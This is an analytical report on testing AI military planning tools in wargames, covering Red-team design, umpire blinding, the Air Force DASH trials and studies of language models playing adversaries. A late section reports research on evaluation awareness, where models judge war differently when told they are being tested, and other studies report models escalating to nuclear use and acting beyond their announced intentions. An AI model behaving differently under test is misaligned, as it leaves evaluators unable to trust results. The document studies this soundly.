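Red gets 100 points per game and a price list for items such as decoys, boats and couriers. To buy something that isn't on the list, Red describes it to White, which sets a price that includes any engineers and lost time, and keeps that price for later games. Zwarts (2025), in *Wargaming and red-teaming*, notes that Red players often act out stereotypes, try things just to see what happens, and choose the most aggressive option. She suggests making Red teams compete, which also produces a range of plans to compare. Perla and McGrady warn that even expert Red teams are "slaves to their own worldviews", so at least one team should include outsiders, perhaps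 a coastguard officer who has spent years chasing smugglers.

If Red knows that Blue has the tool, it will use its best tricks against it, and the comparison between arms will reflect both the tool's quality and Red's response to it. This combined effect is probably the right thing to measure, because armed forces tend to announce these systems and an enemy would know too. Red's budget and the prize for winning stay the same in every arm.

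The umpires should not know which arm they are judging, because that makes it harder for them to favour the tool. Tecott observes that adjudicators work under time pressure, often with goals of their own, and sometimes steer a game toward the result they want. White therefore needs two groups, with controllers who prepare the data and know the arm, and umpires who decide what happens in combat. A clerk copies every order into the same short form, since length and style could easily reveal that software wrote a plan. After each game the umpires guess the arm. They should be right about a third of the time by chance, and if they do much better, the report must state that the blinding failed.

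Written tables and dice settle ordinary engagements. When Red tries something the tables don't cover, the umpires make a ruling, record their reasons and apply it in all later games. Ellison and Shepherd (2024), in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?*, insist that players must hear of a rule change before their next decision, or they will become discouraged. But in this game, announcing a new rule about couriers would reveal to Blue that Red is using them. A workable compromise is to tell each side only the rules that its own officers would know in reality.

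White announces its policy on resets before the first game. If Blue loses more than half the convoy before the fourth turn, White records a loss, restores the ships once and plays on. White records the results of the later turns in a separate column, and they never replace the loss.

### Scoring the plans

The number of ships that arrive is a good measure of what the navy cares about, but in any single game it is poor evidence of how well a player planned. Ellison and Shepherd argue that nobody can judge a decision by its success when chance helped determine the outcome. They add that two players may reach the same decision by quite different reasoning.

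White can remove some of the luck by reusing the opening plans. Each round produces three Blue plans and three Red plans for the same coastline. After the games, White can pair every Blue plan with every Red plan, which gives nine pairings per round and 27 in all, and roll the dice many times for each pairing. A plan that succeeded through luck, or because it met a weak Red cell, will do worse in these replays. The replays cover only the opening, because after that each side reacts to what the other has done. The 27 pairings also involve only nine Blue plans, so they are much less informative than 27 separate games.

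Observers can also record whether the staff asked how Red might respond and which reports they checked before accepting the tool's first choice.

### Tracing a loss to its cause

Rubel recommends that analysts treat a wargame somewhat like military history and follow Clausewitz's method of establishing the facts, tracing effects back to their causes and then evaluating the means used. This works best when written rules, rather than the umpires' wishes, decide the outcomes.

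The log therefore has to contain the true position of every unit, everything the tool received and returned, what the staff looked at, and every ruling and dice roll. White also has to keep a working copy of the tool so that people can still reproduce its answers after the supplier replaces the underlying model.

Suppose Blue loses seven of its twelve ships to small boats hiding among fishing boats. The analysts return to the moment before the convoy sailed and change one thing at a time.

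The analysis begins with the game's model. The umpires gave each boat a 30% chance of hitting a ship, and the lowest figure any of the experts would defend is 15%. If the convoy gets through at 15%, the loss depends on a disputed number and may be an artefact of the model. If the convoy still loses five ships at 15%, the loss doesn't depend on which of the two figures is right.

Next, the analysts add the boats' true positions to the tool's data. The tool now ranks a different plan first, with a patrol ahead of the convoy. This shows that it can use the information but didn't have it before. It might still have warned the staff that the information was missing, so the analysts take the true positions out again and add one report stating that no sensor has searched the fishing grounds. If the tool recommends the original plan with the same confidence, it is treating an unsearched area as an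 empty one, which is a fault its developers need to fix.

Finally, they show the original screen to several new staffs who don't know how the game ended. If most of them choose the same plan as the first staff, the cause is probably how the tool presents its plans or how the navy trains its officers. If most ask about the fishing boats, the first staff made a mistake that most other staffs would have avoided.

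A language model may give a different answer each time, so the analysts should repeat each of these queries perhaps 20 times. If the original plan comes first in 18 of 20 runs before a change and in 3 of 20 afterwards, the change almost certainly mattered. A loss can also have more than one cause. If either a warning from the tool or a sceptical officer would have saved the convoy, the navy doesn't need to decide which failure was to blame and can start with the one that is cheaper to fix.

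### What it costs and what to drop

Estimates of what wargames cost vary with the kind of game people have in mind. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* quotes a British defence manual that describes them as "typically at relatively low cost", but the paper itself calls them costly. The strait design is one of the more expensive kinds. Each game needs 18 people, including six from White, so three games at once need 54. If a game takes two days, the three rounds take 324 person-days. Training the staffs for two days and letting the Red cells practise for three adds 84, for a total of 408, not counting time spent writing scenarios or replaying losses. Adding a fourth arm with the same balance would require four staffs, four Red cells and four rounds, or 576 person-days of play alone.

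Testers should cut elaborate displays and detailed simulators first, since a paper map and a table of odds are enough for most of the test. They should also keep the test separate from live exercises. Anderson and Dilegge's first rule in War on the Rocks is never to mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and a real-world exercise, because mixing them prevents proper analysis of any one variable. Having troops waiting to take part also creates the kind of schedule pressure that forced the reset in 2002.

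The games with degraded data can be cut next, which reduces the amount of play by a third. Analysts can instead run the tool on a degraded copy of the saved data afterwards and see whether its ranking changes, although they won't learn how a staff would have reacted. With three staffs and two arms, the order of play no longer balances exactly. Blind umpires should stay because they cost little more than a clerk.

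If the navy can run only one game, it should drop the comparison and keep the free Red cell and the log. One game can still reveal a way the tool can fail, and if that failure recurs in the replays, it is worth fixing even without a control group.

A still cheaper exercise can come first. *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (Department of War, 2026) describes a wargame-like exercise that explores how cyber attacks would affect a system's ability to carry out its mission. It aims to find weaknesses early, because late discovery leads to costly design changes or to vulnerable systems in service. A navy could test a planning tool this way while the developers can still change the design, adding couriers and decoys to the cyber attacks.

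## Have AI planning tools faced an opponent who adapts?

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which compared military staff with AI planning tools. In the most quoted result, the best tool took under a minute per problem and 97% of its plans could have worked, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans could have worked. The published accounts describe no opponent who could respond to the plans, so they don't show whether the plans would have succeeded against one.

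### One decision at a time

DASH tests planning one decision at a time, using an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen of these belong to battle management, the direction of operations while they are under way. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes the three decisions tested. DASH-1 covered whether and how to act on something the sensors have found, and DASH-2 covered which available weapon best suits a target. DASH-3 added everything else an attack needs, such as tankers, jamming and a route.

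In DASH-1, in April 2025, a US and Canadian staff played one scenario by conventional means and then a similar one with AI. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff made decisions seven times as fast with the tools, and that the tools made errors about as often as people did. But the first scenario had given the staff practice for the second, the same problem as in Kass's example of the old and new sensors. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed, but it could easily hide a modest loss of quality from using the tools.

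In July, six companies and a team of military programmers in DASH-2 watched battle managers at work, then had two weeks to build tools for choosing weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which works out at 400 times the rate. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day.

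Henley gives a more positive account in the Air Force's press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, since people also sometimes choose the wrong weapon. A single correction to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

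Two of the companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 per problem would be faulty, and no battle manager has time to find them. The tools rank their suggestions, so a user might check only the top few, but a tool that fails to account for cloud cover may well rank an infrared weapon first even though clouds can block its sensor.

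### What the 97% measures

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with seven teams of developers and with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Its problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports "97% viability and tactical validity". Richards and Arrington explain that this essentially means whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan that sends a fighter further than its fuel allows would fail, but a plan to bomb a decoy could pass if the fighter can get there with the right bomb.

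Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* attributes the scoring to the Air Force. Neither that article nor Henley's identifies the scorers or states how many plans they scored or whether they knew which plans came from software. Blind scoring would have been worthwhile because, although checking fuel is mostly arithmetic, judging whether a plan is tactically valid is partly a matter of opinion.

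The 97% is also the best tool's score, whereas the 48% describes people in general. Picking the top scorer after the test makes it look better than it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each get 85% of plans right in the long run, and each is scored on 20 plans. The best of the seven will most likely get 19 right, or 95%, by luck. Even 85% would be far above 48%, so luck can't explain the whole gap. But a navy that bought one of the other six tools should not expect 97%.

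Preparation probably explains more. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, told Breaking Defense that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating given targets. Before the winning tool received the problems, the company behind it had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The reported time of under a minute excludes this work, which somebody would have to repeat in war whenever the data changed.

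The human participants had an hour to solve problems that involved space, cyber and naval forces, although most of them had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* adds that the group included senior as well as junior operators.

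The result still has value. Real staffs also get tired, face unfamiliar problems and forget parts of the briefing, and a tool that doesn't would help them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. Her figure is lower than 97%, but she may have been judging how much work a plan still needed rather than whether it was feasible.

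### Could anyone respond to the plans?

A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH-2 for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. One of the organisers described the 45-minute simulations as "a generic red versus blue" scenario, in which Blue's aircraft would cross to Red's side, bomb or shoot something down "and then get out of town". The article mentions battle managers, programmers and a stream of tasks, but no team playing Red.

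Henley's account of DASH-3 doesn't mention one either. She does describe how the organisers added bad weather by hand, closing airfields or delaying flights, because the simulation could not handle it. The tools and their users therefore had to cope with some surprises. But a Red team, unlike bad weather, would study Blue's plan and close the one airfield that Blue can't do without.

The measures the organisers chose also left out whether the decisions would have beaten an enemy. Their call for proposals for DASH-3, on the tender site BidNet Direct, lists what they wanted to know: how many chances to decide the human-machine team noticed or missed, how fast and how accurately it decided, how confident the operator was, and what technical features the software needed. The call for DASH-2, also on BidNet Direct, has the same list.

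The press accounts may have left out a Red team, but there probably wasn't one, since a victory over live opponents would have made a better headline than speed. Leaving Red out is defensible in a first trial of software that programmers wrote in two weeks, because a cunning opponent adds little to the test while plans still fail because of clouds. But it would be a mistake to cite the 97% later as evidence that the tool plans well against an enemy.

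### A viable plan that loses

Suppose a convoy of 12 merchant ships needs six hours to get through the strait, and Blue has eight fighters to protect it. Plan A keeps all eight over the convoy for six hours. Plan B keeps four there at a time, in two shifts, for 12 hours. The planning tool checks fuel, crews, weapons and timing, and both plans pass.

Red has some armed boats and an old trawler. It can attack as soon as the convoy enters the strait, or it can set the trawler adrift in the narrow channel, wait until the delay has used up Blue's six hours, and then attack. The table gives an invented estimate of how many ships get through.

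| | Red attacks at once | Red blocks the channel first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: eight fighters for six hours | 11 | 5 |
| Plan B: four fighters at a time for 12 hours | 10 | 9 |

A tool that expects an immediate attack will rank plan A first. If *p* is the probability that Red blocks the channel, plan A gets 11 − 6*p* ships through on average and plan B gets 10 − *p*, so plan A is better only if *p* is below 0.2. A Red commander who has watched Blue send up all its fighters at once will block the channel nearly every time.

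Both plans would count as viable by the DASH-3 standard. Their score would stay at 100% whatever Red did, because there are enough fuel and crews for the operation as Blue planned it. A better tool might detect that plan A has no reserve and warn the staff. Testers have to score the plans against Red's replies to find out whether a tool does this.

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test run by computer. Its benchmark, COA-Bench, contains 50 invented scenarios, each with a fixed plan for Blue. Blue won 46 scenarios when Red used a single randomly generated plan, and 41 when Red used the highest-scoring of eight generated plans. Blue's average advantage kept shrinking as the number of plans Red could choose from rose from one to 16.

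The drop may understate what a thinking opponent could do. The benchmark scores each side's plan separately for effectiveness, cost and risk, then compares the scores. Red therefore gains from a plan that is good in general, but gets no extra credit for exploiting a gap in Blue's plan. The trawler would score the same against plan A as against plan B. No real planning tool was used, and the plans came from simple random sampling rather than from a language model.

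Vidra and colleagues also let Blue prepare. Five programs proposed plans, other programs playing Red criticised them, and Blue repaired the best two before choosing one. Blue again won 41 scenarios, although Red now had only four replies to each proposal. The repairs did not measurably reduce the pressure from Red's strongest reply. A planning tool that criticises its own plans may look more careful without being much harder to beat, though a benchmark this simple can't establish this.

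At first, their benchmark also had much the same fault as a wargame with prewritten sensor reports. A setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect on the plans.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in a trial called MASH. Each simulation combined tools from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain as saying that his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though he had also had a week's practice by then. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis was continuing but that early trends resembled those of the previous trials.

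Linking the tools creates a new vulnerability to simple deception. If the first tool mistakes a decoy for a launcher, the second can still choose a suitable weapon and the third can still arrange the right support. A scorer who checked only those later steps would find them correct and pass the plan.

The operators in MASH had orders to stress-test the tools' reasoning and report its limits to the programmers sitting behind them. This is valuable and has something of a Red team's attitude, but looking for errors in a list of options is different from putting out a decoy and waiting to see whether the list changes, as an opponent could.

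The next DASH, in July 2026, came closer to testing AI tools against an opponent who adapts. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that experienced operators wrote the scenarios, which included difficult logistics and rules of engagement that changed during play. Ohlund said the experiment had focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. He added that the Air Force was "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios", which suggests that earlier scenarios had been simple and reactive.

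Game theory needs a second player, but that player can be scripted into the scenario. Henley's article doesn't mention a Red team. It quotes an officer from a Space Force aggressor squadron, a type of unit that plays the enemy in training, but he talks about cooperation between the services. The Air Force hasn't said that he or his colleagues played Red in Las Vegas, which would be an odd omission if they had.

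The Air Force's plans for wargames do include Red. Eliahu Niewood, who heads the Air Force department's studies and analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools for exploring Blue's courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side". *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes him as planning to use them for both sides. This would at least give Blue's plans an opponent that can respond, and it would be easy to repeat many times. But it carries the same danger as KataGo's self-play. If the tool never generates a plan that uses a drifting trawler, Red won't use one and Blue won't prepare for one. Niewood seems aware of this, since he also said that adversaries "may think differently than we do".

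The US Army is developing a tool that would let commanders try out plans during an operation. Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command software has no built-in simulation for this. The tool is still under development, and the early results concern whether it can be built. A simulation inside the planning tool could show staff some of Red's possible responses before they choose a plan, but only responses the programmers had thought of.

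### Studies with an opponent or countermeasures

Older and smaller studies have included parts of what DASH lacks. For *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024), RAND Corporation researchers adapted a commercial tabletop wargame about a fight between an American company and a Russian one, each with perhaps a hundred soldiers or more. They wrote new rules for remotely operated and fully autonomous robotic vehicles, and for vehicles whose AI gives the crew a better picture of their surroundings. The rules also covered these systems' weaknesses, so an enemy could jam them.

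The designers had to set the odds of successful jamming beforehand, as with the simulated missiles in Millennium Challenge. The game can therefore help show how a commander copes with jamming, but not how often jamming would work. The AI was in the vehicles rather than at headquarters, so the experiment did not test whether software recommends good plans.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment in which 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, advised the fictional Green State in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups. They gave one group an estimate of how far Purple had adopted AI and told the other that this was unknown. Everything else was the same for both groups, including Purple's moves. The organisers had fixed those moves beforehand without telling the players, a format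 wargamers call a 1.5-sided game.

The two groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly, and CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not alter the players' strategy. The evidence for this is weak because there were so few players. If each group had about 15 members, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a difference in a yes-or-no choice only if it was around 50 percentage points or more. The players also had no AI tool of their own, but read about a rival's AI and picked responses from a menu of 24.

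Purple escalated in every round no matter what Green did. Fixing Purple's moves made the groups easy to compare, but it would ruin a test of a planning tool.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which intelligence officers used AI. The CIA's digital innovation directorate and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the agency, held it in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis between fictional countries. Each had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a choice of personalities such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" and "Tactician". The players could propose any action, including low-tech ones such as using couriers or trawlers.

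The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters of those who answered the survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all agreed that it "seemed accurate". Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. It is also unclear what "accurate" means here. Brennan and colleagues regard a language model's tendency to make things up as a benefit in wargames, because it can supply plausible details about countries that don't exist. Players can't check such details, and in a test of decision support, an assistant should lose points for inventing facts.

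The chat logs are more useful than the survey. Only one of the six players, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. An opponent might have easily deceived the other five with false reports. But the article describes no opposing team in the April game, and success was measured largely by the players' opinions of their assistants. The Snow Globe software can also play adversaries, which raises separate questions about how language models behave when they command a side.

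Red may have more freedom outside these trials, for instance in classified work, Marine Corps games, the Pentagon's planning project Thunderforge or SABER, a DARPA programme for attacking military AI. In the table, "none described" means only that published accounts describe none.

| Trial and AI | Opponent | Was Red free? | Low-tech methods allowed? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH, 2025: tools for battle managers | Scenario | No free Red described | None described | Speed, number and validity of options |
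| MASH and DASH, 2026: linked or interchangeable tools | Scenario | No free Red described | None described | Mainly speed and number of options |
| COA-Bench: simple plan generators | Program | Only to pick from random plans | No invention possible | Plan scores and simulated wins |
| RAND: AI in combat vehicles | Russian company | Unclear | Jamming, under written rules | Vehicles' performance in combat |
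| CSIS: rival's AI, in a briefing | Purple State | No, moves fixed beforehand | Only what the script contained | Players' choice of responses |
| Snow Globe: GPT-4o assistants | None described | No human Red described | Players could propose any move | Survey and chat logs |

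## How do language models behave as players, opponents and umpires?

A human Red cell takes up many people's time, which limits how often anyone can test a planning tool against one. A language model can play Red hundreds of times overnight. It can also play Blue or umpire, and researchers have tried models in all three roles. For a test against low-tech methods, it matters most whether a model changes its play when the opponent does something unusual, and whether it can come up with unusual moves itself.

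### Why do the models escalate?

Most of the research concerns nuclear crises rather than low-tech methods such as decoys and couriers, but it still shows a good deal about how models play. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated a 14-day crisis among eight nations with each of five models. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, and each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, but the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds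 and preferences.

Elbaum and Panter then reran the eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate, cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They find these results reassuring about the use of such models, but the results also mean that whoever writes Red's prompt can make Red much more or less aggressive with one sentence.

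*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against itself, with no human players. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention, and then secretly and simultaneously chose from a list of 30 actions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

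In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about backing down.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the games cause the escalation. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only when the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, mentions a 2021 study that fits this explanation. It found that nuclear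 use was more likely in heavily automated wargames, before language models were playing them.

Payne's transcripts also give League and Dawson some support. In one, Claude justifies its aggression by pointing out that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". But the game can't be the whole explanation. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of the same scenario without going beyond nuclear signalling. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model version to find out. Models don't always escalate in other AI simulations either. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes some in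 which nuclear use usually stayed limited and decisive victories were rare.

A navy that uses a model to play Red should publish the whole prompt, including Red's goal, and try several goals. If Red attacks the convoy at the first opportunity in every game, it may only be following the prompt.

### Do models adjust to a different opponent?

At low levels of escalation in Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, they went further 70% of the time. Claude's opponents failed to adapt, although their record of past turns showed the pattern. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could only have broken its word by losing control of itself. This is another case of mirror-imaging, like the White cell's expectation in 2002 that Red would switch to mobile phones.

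GPT-5.2 was hard to predict. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back, but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one 12-turn crisis, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and expected GPT-5.2 to carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne concludes that the models recognised danger signs but still forecast restraint.

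One of his examples is weaker than it looks. On the last turn of another game, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose only a "Final Nuclear Warning", which the game's rule for random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's forecast was fairly close to what its opponent had chosen. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the games without, and there were few of either.

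*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studied adaptation in a much simpler game and found that GPT-5.4 was much better at using a description of its opponent than at forming one. Each round, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents are programs that update their expectations by a known formula, so the researchers can calculate exactly what an opponent expects. In one test on recorded games, GPT-5.4 picked the best reply in 66.7% of 54 decisions, rising to 96.3% when it was told what the opponent expected. In another test, it had to work out the expectation from the record, and its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

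Training against one opponent didn't reliably help against others. One trained player gained more than 33 of a possible 50 points per match against a program that repeats winning moves and drops losing ones, but lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for the cause inside three smaller models with public weights. They trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a poker game, from the models' internal activity. In four of five tests, these readings were more accurate than the answers the models wrote when asked. The models also made poor use of the information. A player that always made the best move given the decoded information would have done better in about 95% of games. The internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest moves, and they became less coherent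 as play went on. If larger models share these faults, a staff can't judge its tool's internal estimate of the enemy just by asking it, and a short test may miss errors that build up over a long campaign.

A comparison with people is harder to interpret. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of options that students had received in four crisis exercises at American universities. Depending on the model, the models chose the same option as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Each list had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' about 17% to 33% of the time.

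Agreement between the models and the students fell in the second round, once the crisis had moved beyond the briefing. A change in which exercises were counted could explain much of the drop, because agreement was highest in a wildfire exercise that had only one round and so is missing from the second-round figures. There was also no second group of students to show how often people agree with each other. The models' written reasons are more informative about their value as opponents. The models wrote mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and little about how to outwit anyone.

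A navy could test its tool for this weakness by running the same situation twice. In one run, an officer's note states that the enemy sends orders by courier. In the other, the tool gets only reports from which it could infer this, such as radio traffic that stops just before well-coordinated attacks. If the plan changes only in the first run, staff will have to make such inferences themselves and give them to the tool.

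### One sentence about testing

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play the leader of a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, setting each to low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top.

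With that sentence, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Civilian victims then had the largest influence on 12 of the models, whereas the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 without the sentence. This shift happened mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. The evidence that models gave civilians more weight is much weaker.

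For a test of a planning tool, the change in priorities is more troubling than the lower ratings. A tool that rated every plan lower by the same amount during tests would still rank the plans in the same order. But suppose the tool would recommend striking the launchers in a real crisis, because that is most likely to work, but recommends a slow escort in the test because the launchers are near houses. Red then spends the whole game attacking the escort plan, and nobody tests the strike. A model playing Red might hold back in the same way, which would make Blue's plans look safer than they are.

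Chupilkin's sentence is unusually blunt, and because it mentions human values, it may work partly as an instruction. He doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The models also gave a single rating of whether to go to war, which is quite different from planning a convoy.

But leaving out the sentence may not solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models with public weights differed between test prompts and prompts from real use. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That doesn't prove the models act on the difference, but wargames are full of clues that the situation isn't real, such as invented countries, neat turns and messages marked as exercise traffic.

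Chupilkin recommends varying whether the model is told it is being tested. At the strait, White could give the tool the same reports with and without exercise markings, on a closed network so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. If the ranking changes, the game's results apply only to how the tool behaves when told it is being tested.

### A model plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which George Mason University's National Security Institute set ChatGPT 4.0 against 15 defence attachés and other senior representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort has anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO has five turns to deal with it. The model played Russia. Its prompt set out Russian priorities, gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation. Unlike Payne's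 models, it wrote its own moves, and a gamemaster checked them only for obvious errors.

The model put the officers under pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. The officers disagreed about whether to persist.

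They and four outside experts on Russia recognised much of this behaviour but thought the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a sudden, disproportionate move. The Russia it portrayed had no supply problems, corruption or garbled orders. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

Some participants felt that the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. Wolfe traces this partly to the prompt, which shifted the institutions' weights by only 0.1 when NATO used force or diplomatic protests grew. The model was also old. A newer model with a better prompt might respond more flexibly. No human Red team played the same scenario, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

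The scoring is also a problem for studying unusual opponents, because the reviewers judged whether the model behaved like the Russia they knew. They would probably have marked the model down as unrealistic for using a method Russia had never used, even if the method had beaten NATO.

The US Marine Corps has organised a contest in which winning matters more than resemblance. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that service members, officials and contractors will play against an AI opponent in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. The tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. Harper doesn't describe the opponent as a language model. A company called Strategy Robot built it using game theory, and a language model appears only in the tool that helps players review their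 games.

Four months of play by many people could turn up a trick that reliably beats the AI, like the ring attack in Go. Ideally, the organisers would record more than who won. But the tournament can't reveal much about methods that its software, Command Professional Edition, doesn't model. The announcement also doesn't mention giving players an AI planning tool, so the tournament will test people against an AI opponent, not AI-supported plans.

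### Invention or recitation?

None of these studies directly tested whether a model can invent a low-tech tactic. Payne's models and those of Solopova and colleagues had to choose from fixed lists, so they could not invent one. The model in Wolfe's game was free to invent tactics, but it mostly combined methods Russia is already known for.

League and Dawson ran some Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. They suspect that the model was repeating history instead of reasoning about the game. Their testing was limited, as they admit, and a model is especially likely to repeat history when the date is so famous. It might do better in a scenario with no well-known course of events to follow.

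The strait scenario has a well-known precedent in Millennium Challenge 2002. People have written about that exercise for more than 20 years, so a model that sends its orders by courier and hides boats among fishing vessels may be repeating General Van Riper's plan. White can test for this by changing the facts so that couriers no longer work. For example, the only road from Red's headquarters could cross a bridge that Blue's patrols watch day and night. A model that still sends motorcyclists is probably repeating the plan, while one that finds another way to pass orders, or gives its commanders instructions that will last a week, has responded to the situation. Human Red cells should get the same brief, since people also repeat famous plans.

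A model playing Red would be useful even if it only repeated published tactics, because known tactics can still succeed. In 2002 Blue's staff missed an attack that resembled one described in its own intelligence summary. A model could try every published tactic against a planning tool after each software update, which no human team would have the patience to do. But passing these tests would not show that the tool could withstand an inventive enemy.

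### A thousand runs or twenty odd people

Automated play can be repeated often enough to turn up rare ideas. Suppose a model playing Red proposes blocking the channel with an old trawler in one run out of 500. The chance that the idea comes up at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Suppose human Red cells are 25 times as likely to think of it, with a 5% chance per game. In 20 human games, which would be a very large programme, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

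If a model has no chance of producing an outcome, though, a million runs won't produce it. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak again and again with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. They recommend varying the model, its version and its prompt, and comparing the results with something outside the models, such as human play or mathematically optimal strategies.

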